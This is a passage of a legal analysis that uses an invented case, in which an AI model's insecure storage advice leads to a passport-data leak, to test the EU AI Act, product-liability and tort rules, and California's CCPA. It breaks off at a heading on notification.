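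Repairing a reporting job is not on the list. The closest entry is critical infrastructure, which includes digital infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on draft EU guidelines, explains that this entry covers a system only if it protects the infrastructure from physical harm and the organisation using it is an officially designated critical entity. A fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre can qualify. Software that manages trouble tickets or optimises a network does not qualify under this entry, and neither does a tool used only for cybersecurity.

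The same assistant would be high-risk if its vendor intended it to rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Leaving the final decision to a person would not change that, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. An exception covers limited tasks, such as sorting CVs into categories, if the system does not materially influence the decision. The exception never covers systems that profile people.

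Vendors advertise general assistants for almost any kind of work. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems.

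If the final guidelines keep this wording, many workplace assistants could count as high-risk because of how their vendors sell them, even when customers only ask about storage. It is unclear how far the vendor's duties would then extend to ordinary technical advice. The guidelines do not bind courts, so the usual conclusion that a technical assistant is not high-risk is less certain than the Annex III list suggests.

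### The duties and their dates

The table shows the duties most relevant to the invented case, after the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Vendor and deployer | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Document general-purpose models (Article 53) | Model developer | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
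| Manage systemic risks of the most capable models (Article 55) | Model developer | The same dates |
| Tell users they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Vendor | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content (Article 50) | Vendor | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Provide logging, instructions and human oversight for Annex III systems (Articles 12–14) | Vendor | 2 December 2027 |
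| Use Annex III systems properly and monitor them (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |

The two Article 50 duties would not have prevented the exposure. The engineer already knew that the answer came from an AI assistant, and a digital mark confirming this would not have shown that the advice was unsafe.

#### AI literacy

Under the amended Article 4, vendors and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The duty also covers contractors and others who use AI on the company's behalf. The company must consider these people's knowledge, experience and training, the context in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect. The company does not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

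The old wording, which required companies to do their best to ensure sufficient AI literacy, still matters if the engineer asked the question before 27 July 2026. The Commission wanted to remove the duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a weaker version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). White & Case expects the change to reduce companies' risk when an individual employee lacks the necessary knowledge.

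*AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), confirms that companies need no standard course, outside certificate or AI officer. It advises them to adapt their measures to each role and keep records of them. If the travel company gave its engineers the assistant without any training or guidance, it probably broke Article 4. A short course on insecure advice, with written guidance on access settings, would probably have been enough, even if this engineer ignored both.

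#### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the language model inside an assistant, is one that can perform many different tasks. The duties for these models apply to the vendor only if it developed the model or changed someone else's model substantially enough to become its provider.

Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The developer must also explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build it into their own AI systems. The travel company bought a finished assistant, so it has no right to that explanation.

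For the most capable models, Article 55 adds duties to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Systemic risks are large-scale risks linked to a model's high-impact capabilities. Insecure advice seems to fit this definition poorly because it results from the model's lack of skill rather than its power, though someone could argue that it qualifies when given to thousands of companies.

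Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires them to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. All four lie within the developer's own organisation, so the code does not divide responsibility between a vendor and its customer.

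Incident reporting might be more relevant. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, a serious incident includes a malfunction that indirectly leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right, so the developer of a highly capable model might have to report the travel company's case if it learned of it. The developer could reply that the travel company's security was inadequate before the bad advice. Either way, failing to report the exposure afterwards could not have caused it.

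#### What waits until December 2027

The postponed rules for high-risk systems would have been much more useful. They require the vendor to give instructions that describe the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could endanger fundamental rights. The system must record events automatically, and its design must let people oversee it effectively. The rules also specifically require the vendor to help those people stay aware of automation bias.

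Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the system's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell workers before using the system at work. In a case like the travel company's, meeting these duties could have produced a warning about access settings and a record of the conversation.

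Some systems will be exempt from the new rules even after December 2027. If the vendor lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before then, the rules generally apply only after a significant change to its design. Vendors often update hosted assistants, so this exemption may not last long, although not every update will be a significant change. Vendors and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

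### How a deployer can become the provider

From the same date, Article 25 makes a deployer responsible for the vendor's duties if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The travel company could become a provider by setting up the assistant to rank job applicants, and it would then have to carry out the provider's testing, documentation and assessment for that system. Renaming the assistant for internal technical support or connecting it to the storage folder would not make the company a provider, because neither change makes the assistant high-risk.

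The original vendor would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate. Under the amended article, it must supply documentation and technical access, and disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

Which company has the provider's duties could therefore depend on how the vendor marketed the assistant. If the vendor advertised it for recruitment, the travel company would be using it for its original purpose, and the vendor would normally remain the provider. If the vendor clearly excluded recruitment, the travel company would have changed the purpose and could have the provider's duties instead.

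### Fines, but no compensation

The Act sets maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other listed duties. The higher figure applies to most companies. Developers of general-purpose models also face fines of up to €15 million or 3%.

If the travel company broke a listed deployer duty, such as one in Article 26, its maximum fine would normally be the higher of €15 million and 3% of its turnover, which is €6 million. For "small mid-cap" companies, the amended Act uses the lower figure. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as companies above the small and medium-sized category with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The travel company's turnover is too high, but it could still qualify through its balance sheet, which would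 reduce the maximum to €6 million.

Article 4 is not among the duties listed for these fines, so each member state sets the penalty for a deployer that neglects AI literacy. According to the European Commission, national market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4. A vendor can face stricter enforcement if the same company or group developed both the assistant and its model. The Commission's AI Office then generally supervises the vendor and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% for breaking any applicable provision, including Article 4. National authorities would still supervise the travel company.

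None of this money goes to the people whose passport numbers leaked. Fines from the AI Office go into the EU budget. Those people can complain to an authority under Article 85, which may lead to an investigation, but the Act gives them no right to compensation, so they need to claim it under another law.

### Using a breach as evidence

A breach of the AI Act can still help a claimant under another law by supporting an argument that a company was careless or that its product was defective. The Bundesnetzagentur says that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it causes harm. This regulator's opinion does not bind courts, but they commonly consider legal duties when deciding how a careful company should have behaved.

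The evidence is much stronger if the duty was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and compliance would probably have prevented it. Article 4 has some connection with the leak because AI literacy includes awareness of possible harm. Causation is harder to prove because, in experiments, general cautions have done little to help people recognise bad advice. The claimant has a better argument if ordinary training for that role would have included a rule against public folders. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made causation easier to prove in some cases, but claimants must now rely on other rules of evidence.

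An Article 4 breach would add little to a GDPR claim against the travel company, since the company already has to prove that its security was adequate. Claimants need such evidence more against the vendor, but they have no clear breach to rely on. Poor AI training for the vendor's own staff would help them only if it contributed to the assistant's bad advice.

A high-risk case after December 2027 could be very different. Suppose a vendor sells a recruitment assistant and knows that it often recommends storing applicants' files in public folders, but leaves this out of the instructions. If a company follows such a recommendation and the files leak, the omission would be strong evidence against the vendor.

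Complying with the Act is only weak evidence of care in the hypothetical case, because the Act sets no accuracy standard for an ordinary assistant's technical advice. A vendor could meet all its duties under the Act and still have tested that advice badly.

### What remains in the invented case

The vendor had to support its own staff's AI literacy, follow the Article 50 rules and, if it developed the model, meet the duties for general-purpose models. None of these duties required it to give correct advice about the folder.

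The travel company had to support the engineer's AI literacy. If it did nothing, it may face a national penalty, although its missing storage safeguards are a much more serious problem under the GDPR. If the engineer had used a private account the company had never approved, the company might argue that it was not the deployer of that assistant, because the Act defines a deployer as someone using a system "under its authority".

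The engineer, using the company's approved assistant at work, has no separate duty under Article 4.

### A gap or a sensible division of labour

One view is that the AI Act rightly leaves this case to the GDPR. Under Article 2(7), the GDPR still applies, so the travel company's security duty already covers the folder. Applying the high-risk rules to every assistant would also impose heavy costs on harmless uses, such as drafting emails, to prevent a mistake that a storage setting can stop.

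Critics can answer that the GDPR places no duty on the vendor in advice-only use, even though the vendor can improve the assistant for all its customers at once. The amending regulation lists poor accuracy and robustness among the risks that the high-risk rules address. Yet whether those rules apply depends on the system's purpose, regardless of how much damage a wrong answer can do, so a tool that ranks ten job applicants can be high-risk while an assistant whose advice exposes 40,000 passport numbers is not.

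The division of labour makes sense for the deployer, since a second set of security duties would add little to the GDPR. It is less convincing for the vendor, which may have no specific regulatory duty to test whether its assistant's security advice is safe. A duty to test for common security mistakes and disclose known weaknesses would address this problem with less burden than classifying every assistant as high-risk, which would be excessive.

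The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add new ones, but only within the areas already in Annex III. General technical advice is not one of those areas, so adding it would probably require new legislation.

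## Test a claim against the vendor under EU product-liability and fault rules

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives the passport holders a claim for compensation against the vendor, which leaves EU product-liability law and national tort law. Product liability is strict, meaning it does not depend on carelessness, while tort claims usually do. A product-liability claim over the passport leak would fail because that law does not compensate people for data leaks. A claim for carelessness could cover the leak, but the passport holders would have to prove much more.

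### Which assistants the new directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products released after 9 December, and the old directive covers only those released before that day, so neither directive would have covered a product released on 9 December. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

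A directive takes effect through national legislation, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, a law-firm memo by Michot and Kristensen (2026), still described that legislation as pending in May. A claimant should therefore check the national statute first. If a country misses the deadline, the directive does not bind a private company such as the vendor. A court can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows.

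Most assistants now in use reached the market before the deadline. Product Law Perspective (2026), a law blog, explains that such products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Under recital 40, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can do this, and the product then counts as new from the day of the change.

Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. Giving an advice-only assistant the power to alter storage settings would probably qualify. Replacing the assistant's language model is harder to classify, because the vendor could argue that it always planned to replace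 models and that the new one is safer.

There is also some doubt about when a hosted assistant reaches the market. Product-safety law usually applies this test to each individual unit, but a hosted assistant has no units. The vendor would argue for the day it launched the service, while a company that subscribed in 2027 might argue for the start of its subscription.

The claim over the leaked passports fails under both directives, so the date hardly matters. The date could decide a claim over deleted data, because the 1985 directive does not list lost data as damage and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software.

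### Whether bad advice is a product

The new directive covers software even when customers only use it over the internet. If the vendor is based outside the EU, claimants can also sue the importer or the vendor's authorised representative in the EU. Free open-source software is exempt only when nobody supplies it commercially, so the exemption does not cover an assistant that costs €60,000 a year.

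The vendor's best argument comes from recital 13, under which product-liability rules should not apply to information, such as the content of e-books and other digital files. The vendor can argue that an assistant's answer is the same kind of content, so the software worked properly and only the answer's content was wrong.

The vendor can support this with VI v KRONE-Verlag, a case under the old directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) describes a column in an Austrian newspaper that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column gave the treatment time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

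The CJEU held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The advice was a service, and the newspaper was only its medium. The advice was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics because it concerned neither the newspaper's presentation nor its use. Strict liability therefore could not apply to the publisher, the printer or the column's author, although a claim based on fault remained possible.

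The parallel with the travel company is close. Like the reader, the engineer followed wrong instructions about something else, in this case a storage folder. If the assistant is only a medium for advice, the claim fails at this point.

The claimant can reply that the assistant does more than carry advice. A person wrote the horseradish column before the newspaper printed it, and the newspaper could have printed correct advice without being made any differently. An assistant's answer exists only because the software produced it. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and this software's purpose is to answer questions. A tendency to recommend public access where narrower access would work is therefore a characteristic of the product, and the bad answer is evidence of that tendency.

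This reply is the stronger argument, partly because only a recital excludes information, while Article 4 includes software without that exception. But it requires the claimant to show a fault in the system, and one wrong answer may not be enough because it might be a rare accident.

The vendor could also argue that it sells a service, which the directive does not cover. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) tentatively proposes asking who is primarily using the software. Software is a product if the provider makes it available as a tool for others, but if the provider uses it to deliver something else, the result is a service, which might include certain outputs of the software. The institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, considers a companion chatbot for consumers clearly a product. The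 travel company's assistant looks like a tool too, because the engineer opens it, writes the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

Even if the assistant were a service, the software behind it might still be a product. The institute bases this on Veedfald, a 2001 case in which one hospital made a defective liquid that another used to treat a patient. It accepts that the comparison may not hold if the software and the service are too closely integrated, as they arguably are in an assistant. Only the CJEU can settle these questions.

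### Whether the loss counts as damage

Article 6 lists the only types of damage the directive covers. These are death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health, damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that are not in professional use. Only individuals can claim, so the travel company cannot use the directive to recover its own losses.

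| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies passport numbers | No | Recital 20 distinguishes leaks from destroyed or corrupted data |
| A customer worries about identity fraud | No | A privacy infringement does not count by itself (recital 24) |
| A fraudster's use of a passport number costs a customer money | No | Pure economic loss does not count by itself (recital 24) |
| A customer develops a diagnosed psychological illness | Possibly | Personal injury |
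| The travel company loses its booking records | No | The claimant is a company and the data are professional (recital 22) |
| Customers lose private photographs | Probably | Destroyed private data |

The passport leak fails this test even if a court accepts that the assistant is a product and that its advice was defective. The outsider copied the numbers without destroying or altering them. The directive also would not have covered the numbers if the engineer had deleted them, because the travel company used them for business.

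The one narrow exception is for customers who become ill after the leak. They have suffered more than a privacy infringement and could claim for personal injury. The European Law Institute notes that anxiety below the medical threshold is not enough. If one in a thousand of the 40,000 people affected developed a diagnosed illness, 40 people would have a possible claim, and each would still have to link the illness to the leak.

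Recital 20 of the Product Liability Directive leaves data leaks to data-protection law, which does not cover the vendor of an assistant that only gives advice. An ordinary victim of a leak therefore has no claim against the vendor under either law.

#### If the advice deletes private photographs

Suppose the travel company also lets customers keep holiday photographs in their accounts. When the storage fills up, the engineer asks the assistant how to free space. The assistant recommends a clean-up command, the engineer runs it, and it permanently deletes the photographs.

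The directive covers this kind of loss, though the vendor could dispute whether the data were private. The customers took the pictures for themselves, but the travel company stored them as part of its business. The directive does not specify whose use counts. Its aim of protecting private individuals suggests that the customers' use does, and storage alone should not make the pictures professional data. The answer could change if the company had also used the pictures in its advertising, because recital 22 excludes data in professional use "even if not exclusively so". A customer who sold some of the pictures would probably lose the claim for those too.

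The amount could be small. Losing files does not automatically count as a financial loss if the customer can restore them free of charge, for example from a backup. Otherwise the customer can claim the cost of recovering or recreating them. If 2,000 customers each had to spend €50 on recovery, the vendor would owe €100,000, more than it charges the travel company in a year. The liability cap in its contract would not protect the vendor, because Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit an injured person's compensation.

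Most people would mind losing the pictures far more than losing the €50. National law determines whether they can be compensated for that distress, and Michot and Kristensen give distress over irreplaceable family photographs as an example of a loss that member states may recognise or exclude. Photographs of identifiable people are also personal data, so the customers could pursue the travel company under the GDPR at the same time.

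### Whether the assistant was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective and based on what the public at large is entitled to expect, taking into account the vendor's intended group of users.

In the photograph case, the vendor will argue that everyone knows assistants make mistakes. It can cite tests in which leading models often gave insecure answers to claim that nobody could expect better. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because defectiveness depends on what people are entitled to expect, and an industry cannot lower that standard just by performing badly. A court could accept that an assistant will sometimes be wrong and still find it defective if it recommends a deletion without mentioning that it is permanent, when a safer command would have freed the space. The claimant cannot rely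 only on a newer model that gets the answer right, because Article 7(3) prevents a court from treating a product as defective solely because a better one exists.

The vendor may also blame the engineer for not checking the command. But the directive takes account of reasonably foreseeable use, which under recital 31 includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. An engineer who runs a recommended command in a hurry is a similar case, especially as several experiments have found that people follow a machine's wrong advice.

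Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe either. Under Recital 31, a vendor cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a footer stating that AI can make mistakes gives it little protection. But a specific warning that the command would permanently delete customers' photographs would have been part of the advice, and might have made that advice safe enough.

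The vendor also cannot rely on the fact that nobody programmed this particular answer. Under recital 32 of the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a study of chatbots written before the new rules took effect, mentions a reading on which a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning is beyond its manufacturer's control, but the directive makes that reading hard to defend.

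The two remaining defences look weak for a hosted assistant. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after launch, but not if an update within its control caused the defect. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A vendor would struggle to show this, at least for common mistakes, because researchers have published so many tests of unsafe technical advice.

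### How a claimant can prove it

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A customer who has lost photographs knows very little about the assistant, so the directive makes the claim somewhat easier to prove.

Once the customer shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. For the deleted photographs, this could include test results on deletion commands, complaints from other customers and the version of the model that answered. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to present technical material in an understandable form.

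The conversation may be harder to obtain. The travel company has it, but the customer is suing the vendor, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The customer may have to rely on the vendor's copy, if it kept one, or sue both companies.

Several presumptions can then replace missing proof, although the vendor may rebut all of them.

- **The vendor withholds evidence.** If it does not disclose what the court has ordered, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.
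- **The assistant breaks a mandatory safety rule.** The rule must protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The AI Act has no such rule for an ordinary assistant's technical advice, so this is unlikely to help.
- **The assistant obviously malfunctions.** Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A fluent answer that turns out to be wrong is much less obvious.
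- **The damage is typical of the defect.** Once the customer has proved the defect, the court presumes the causal link. Lost files are a typical result of a bad deletion command.
- **Proof is excessively difficult.** If technical complexity makes the case too hard to prove even after disclosure, the customer need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The last of these is probably the most useful. Recital 48 names machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the customer does not have to explain how the AI system works. The customer still needs some evidence that a defect is likely, and asking the assistant the same question repeatedly would provide it.

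### The effect of the engineer's decision

In this example, the assistant only recommended a command, and the engineer chose to run it. The European Law Institute notes that this may make causation harder to prove, because an AI system's output may only prompt a person to make the decision that leads to the harm. National law determines whether that decision breaks the causal link.

The customers have a good answer if the engineer did exactly what the assistant recommended without knowing that it would delete the photographs, because following the advice was the expected result of giving it. The causal link is much weaker if the engineer recognised the danger and went ahead, or altered the command before running it.

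If the causal link holds, the engineer's carelessness does not reduce what the vendor owes the customers, because under Article 13 a manufacturer stays fully liable when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The customers could claim their whole loss from the vendor even if the travel company had no backup and had let one engineer delete everything. The vendor could then try to recover part of the money from the travel company under national law.

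Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone they are responsible for, can reduce the claim. If the engineer had carelessly followed the same advice at home and lost family photographs, a court could reduce the engineer's compensation.

If the assistant had run the command itself, the vendor could not blame the engineer's decision and could hardly describe the deletion as only information.

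### A claim that the vendor was careless

The directive does not affect other claims under national law, which can cover losses it does not list. For the passport holders, a fault-based claim is the only realistic way to get compensation from the vendor. The EU has no common negligence rules, so the requirements differ between countries.

In Germany, the usual starting point is section 823 of the Civil Code, which protects certain rights against intentional or negligent harm. The passport holders could argue that the vendor infringed their general right of personality, which includes some control over personal information. They would have to prove that the vendor failed to take reasonable care, that such care would have prevented the leak, and that they suffered a loss the law compensates.

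Each step is difficult. One wrong answer does not prove that the vendor was careless. The claimants would need to show, for example, that the vendor's own tests had found that the assistant repeatedly recommended public folders, and that the vendor released it anyway. They would have to prove this without the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions, which apply only to product-liability claims. The vendor could also argue that its duty of care does not extend to 40,000 strangers whose data it never saw, and that it could expect a company holding passport numbers to block public folders.

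A claim against the vendor may not recover enough money to justify the effort. German courts compensate non-material harm to personality rights only when the infringement is serious, so a claimant who might get roughly €100 from the travel company under the GDPR would probably not get it from the vendor. The claim makes more sense if the claimant lost a lot of money to identity fraud or the travel company is insolvent.

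### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a study of how to manage the risks of advanced AI, explains that the directive would have given claimants access to documentation about high-risk systems. It is unclear whether they will get that information without the directive.

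The proposal also included a presumption of causality. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act*, a claimant would have had to show that the defendant broke a legal duty, that its fault probably influenced the AI system's output, and that the output led to the damage. A court would then have presumed the link between the fault and the output, which is the hardest part for an outsider to prove.

The passport holders would have gained very little from the proposal, since the assistant is probably not high-risk and they have no clear breach of duty to point to. According to Recital 15, the proposal also did not need to cover cases like the engineer's, where an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided to act on it, because lawyers can trace such harm to the human act in the usual way.

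The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the Council, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

The European Parliament debated the subject again on 22 October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Stanciuc reports that the Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development.

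On the centre-right, Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which have yet to take effect. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The split does not fully follow party lines. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, lists the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

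Neither side's argument fits the passport leak very well. The new product-liability directive already covers the injuries and damage to homes that an exploding charger causes, including when software is the cause. It does not cover the kind of loss the passport holders suffered. Kokalari's reply does not address that gap, because the AI Act provides no compensation. Reviving the 2022 text would not close the gap either, unless legislators extended it to advice that a person follows.

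### Whether an AI's answer is the vendor's own statement

In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich regional court held Google responsible for what its AI wrote in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Two publishers complained that these summaries had linked them to scams and subscription traps. The AI had confused them with other businesses, and the first source it cited did not mention them.

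Google argued that it was only showing other people's information and so had to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The court disagreed. The summary answered the question in its own words and structure, and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the court treated the claims as Google's own statements.

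The court also rejected the argument that users could check the links. A person is usually still liable for a statement that others could disprove through further research. The summary was understandable on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every source.

The judgment is not final. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes rulings along similar lines from other German courts, in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamburg case concerned a chatbot's invented claim. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so that court may decide the issue first. Vetrugno concludes that any company offering a generative system to the public "now owns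 what that system says".

That goes too far for private technical advice. The Munich reasoning does help the passport holders, because the vendor would find it hard to present the recommendation to open the folder as somebody else's. It also weakens any argument that the vendor bears no responsibility because the engineer could have checked the answer.

But the publishers were harmed by the statement itself, which was false, about them and visible to the public. The assistant's answer went to one engineer, mentioned no passport holder, and harmed the passport holders only after the engineer acted on it. The publishers also asked for an interim injunction, an order to stop making the claims. German law does not require fault for such an order, but it does for damages under section 823.

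Treating the answer as the vendor's own statement could hurt a product-liability claim, because it makes the vendor look more like the writer of the horseradish column, whom the CJEU also exempted from strict liability. Someone claiming for deleted photographs would do better to describe the answer as the output of a defective product. The passport holders, who have to prove carelessness, can use the Munich reasoning more safely, but they would still need evidence of what the vendor knew about its assistant's advice before the engineer asked for it.

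## Apply US state privacy and breach laws

Under US state law, the travel company's largest risk is a lawsuit by the 10,000 Californians, who can claim a sum set by statute without proving that the leak harmed them. At current rates, the total would be between $1.07 million and $7.99 million. The vendor again owes them nothing if its assistant only gave advice, because these laws, like the GDPR, impose duties on companies that hold or process personal data.

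### The layers of state law

A company's duties depend mainly on where the people in its records live, so one open folder can bring in the laws of many states. Every state has a breach-notification statute, which requires companies to tell residents when someone has obtained certain data about them. Many states also have a comprehensive privacy statute, which gives residents rights over their data and requires reasonable security. IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), a news agency report, counted 22 such states in June. Attorneys general enforce most of these statutes, and residents usually cannot sue under them. California, the main exception, lets residents sue over certain breaches.

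No federal law has displaced these statutes. House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026 to replace the state privacy laws with one national standard, but the parties were still divided over it at a hearing in June. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), a privacy specialist called the chance of a comprehensive law passing before the end of the year "vanishingly small". Meanwhile, new state privacy statutes will take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028.

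*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate House proposal aimed at state AI laws. The proposal would probably not affect a claim over the open folder, because breach laws apply whether the bad advice came from an assistant or a colleague.

### What the Californians must prove

Section 1798.150 of California's Civil Code, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), provides the right to sue. FindLaw reproduces the text as it stood on 1 January 2026. The CCPA covers for-profit companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $26.625 million (Orrick, *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025*, 2024). The travel company's revenue is far above that.

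Section 1798.150 covers only a few kinds of data. A person's name is covered only in combination with something more sensitive, such as a Social Security number, medical information or a passport number. An email address is also covered if it comes with a password that opens the account. Names with travel dates would not be covered, although the GDPR would still protect them.

The data must also be unencrypted and unredacted. If the company had encrypted the files and kept the key elsewhere, the claim would fail, even though the folder was open to the internet for nine days. Encryption protects a company more here than in Europe, where it is one of several measures a court weighs.

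Next, there must have been "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure". Exfiltration means copying data out of a system, which the outsider did. The wording would matter much more if nobody had downloaded anything. The company would argue that the statute requires unauthorised access in every case, and the claimants could reply that making a folder public is itself a disclosure. In Shah v. Capital One (2025), a federal court in California let a claim proceed over data that a bank had allegedly sent to other companies through tracking tools on its website, with no hacker involved. But those companies had allegedly received the data, so a claim over a folder that nobody opened would be weaker.

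Finally, the loss must result from the company's failure to maintain reasonable security procedures and practices appropriate to the nature of the information. The Californians have to prove this failure, whereas under the GDPR the company has to disprove it. A single mistake by an engineer is not enough, because the duty concerns procedures. The assistant's advice therefore helps the company most on this point, because the company can present the exposure as one understandable mistake in an otherwise sound system. However, its missing safeguards show that the system was not sound.

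The CCPA does not list the measures that reasonable security requires. In 2016 California's attorney general said that a set of 20 controls from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, was the minimum for any organisation that holds personal information. One of them is to limit access to people who need it. That view does not bind a court, but claimants can cite it, and the company would struggle to explain why one engineer could give the whole internet access to the data.

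Before claiming statutory damages, a resident must give the company 30 days' written notice. If the company cures the violation in that time, the claim cannot go ahead. But introducing reasonable security after a breach does not cure that breach, and it is hard to see what else could once the data has been downloaded. A resident who claims only actual financial losses need not give notice.

### What 10,000 claims could cost

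The CCPA originally set damages at $100 to $750 per person per incident. California adjusts these amounts for inflation, and *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025) gives the current range as $107 to $799. Someone with larger actual losses can claim those instead. The next adjustment is due in January 2027.

| Award per person | Total for 10,000 people |
|---|---|
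| $107, the minimum | $1.07 million |
| $300, an illustration | $3 million |
| $799, the maximum | $7.99 million |

The court sets the amount by considering factors such as the seriousness and persistence of the misconduct, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful, and the company's assets. The travel company can point out that it was careless rather than wilful and that the exposure lasted nine days. The claimants can respond that the passport numbers had been unencrypted for much longer. Under the GDPR, the degree of fault does not affect the amount of compensation.

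California's minimum award per person is close to the €100 that Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested for loss of control over data. The number of recipients would differ more, because a US class action for damages normally includes everyone affected unless they opt out, while German claimants must sue or register. A Californian class would win at least $1.07 million, compared with €150,000 in Germany if only 5% of the people affected there won €100 each.

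Few companies pay such sums, because most of these cases settle. Hanna Andersson, a children's clothing company, paid $400,000 to settle one of the first lawsuits to invoke the CCPA, or about $2 for each of roughly 200,000 customers. Those customers had a weak CCPA claim because the hack happened before the law took effect, so the passport holders could reasonably expect more. The travel company's terms may also require customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator, which can prevent a class action.

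California's attorney general and its privacy agency can also seek penalties. Orrick gives the general maximum as $2,663 per violation. If each of the 10,000 residents counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $26.63 million, but judging by recent state settlements, the actual penalty would probably be far lower.

### Notification, and an exposure seen only by colleagues

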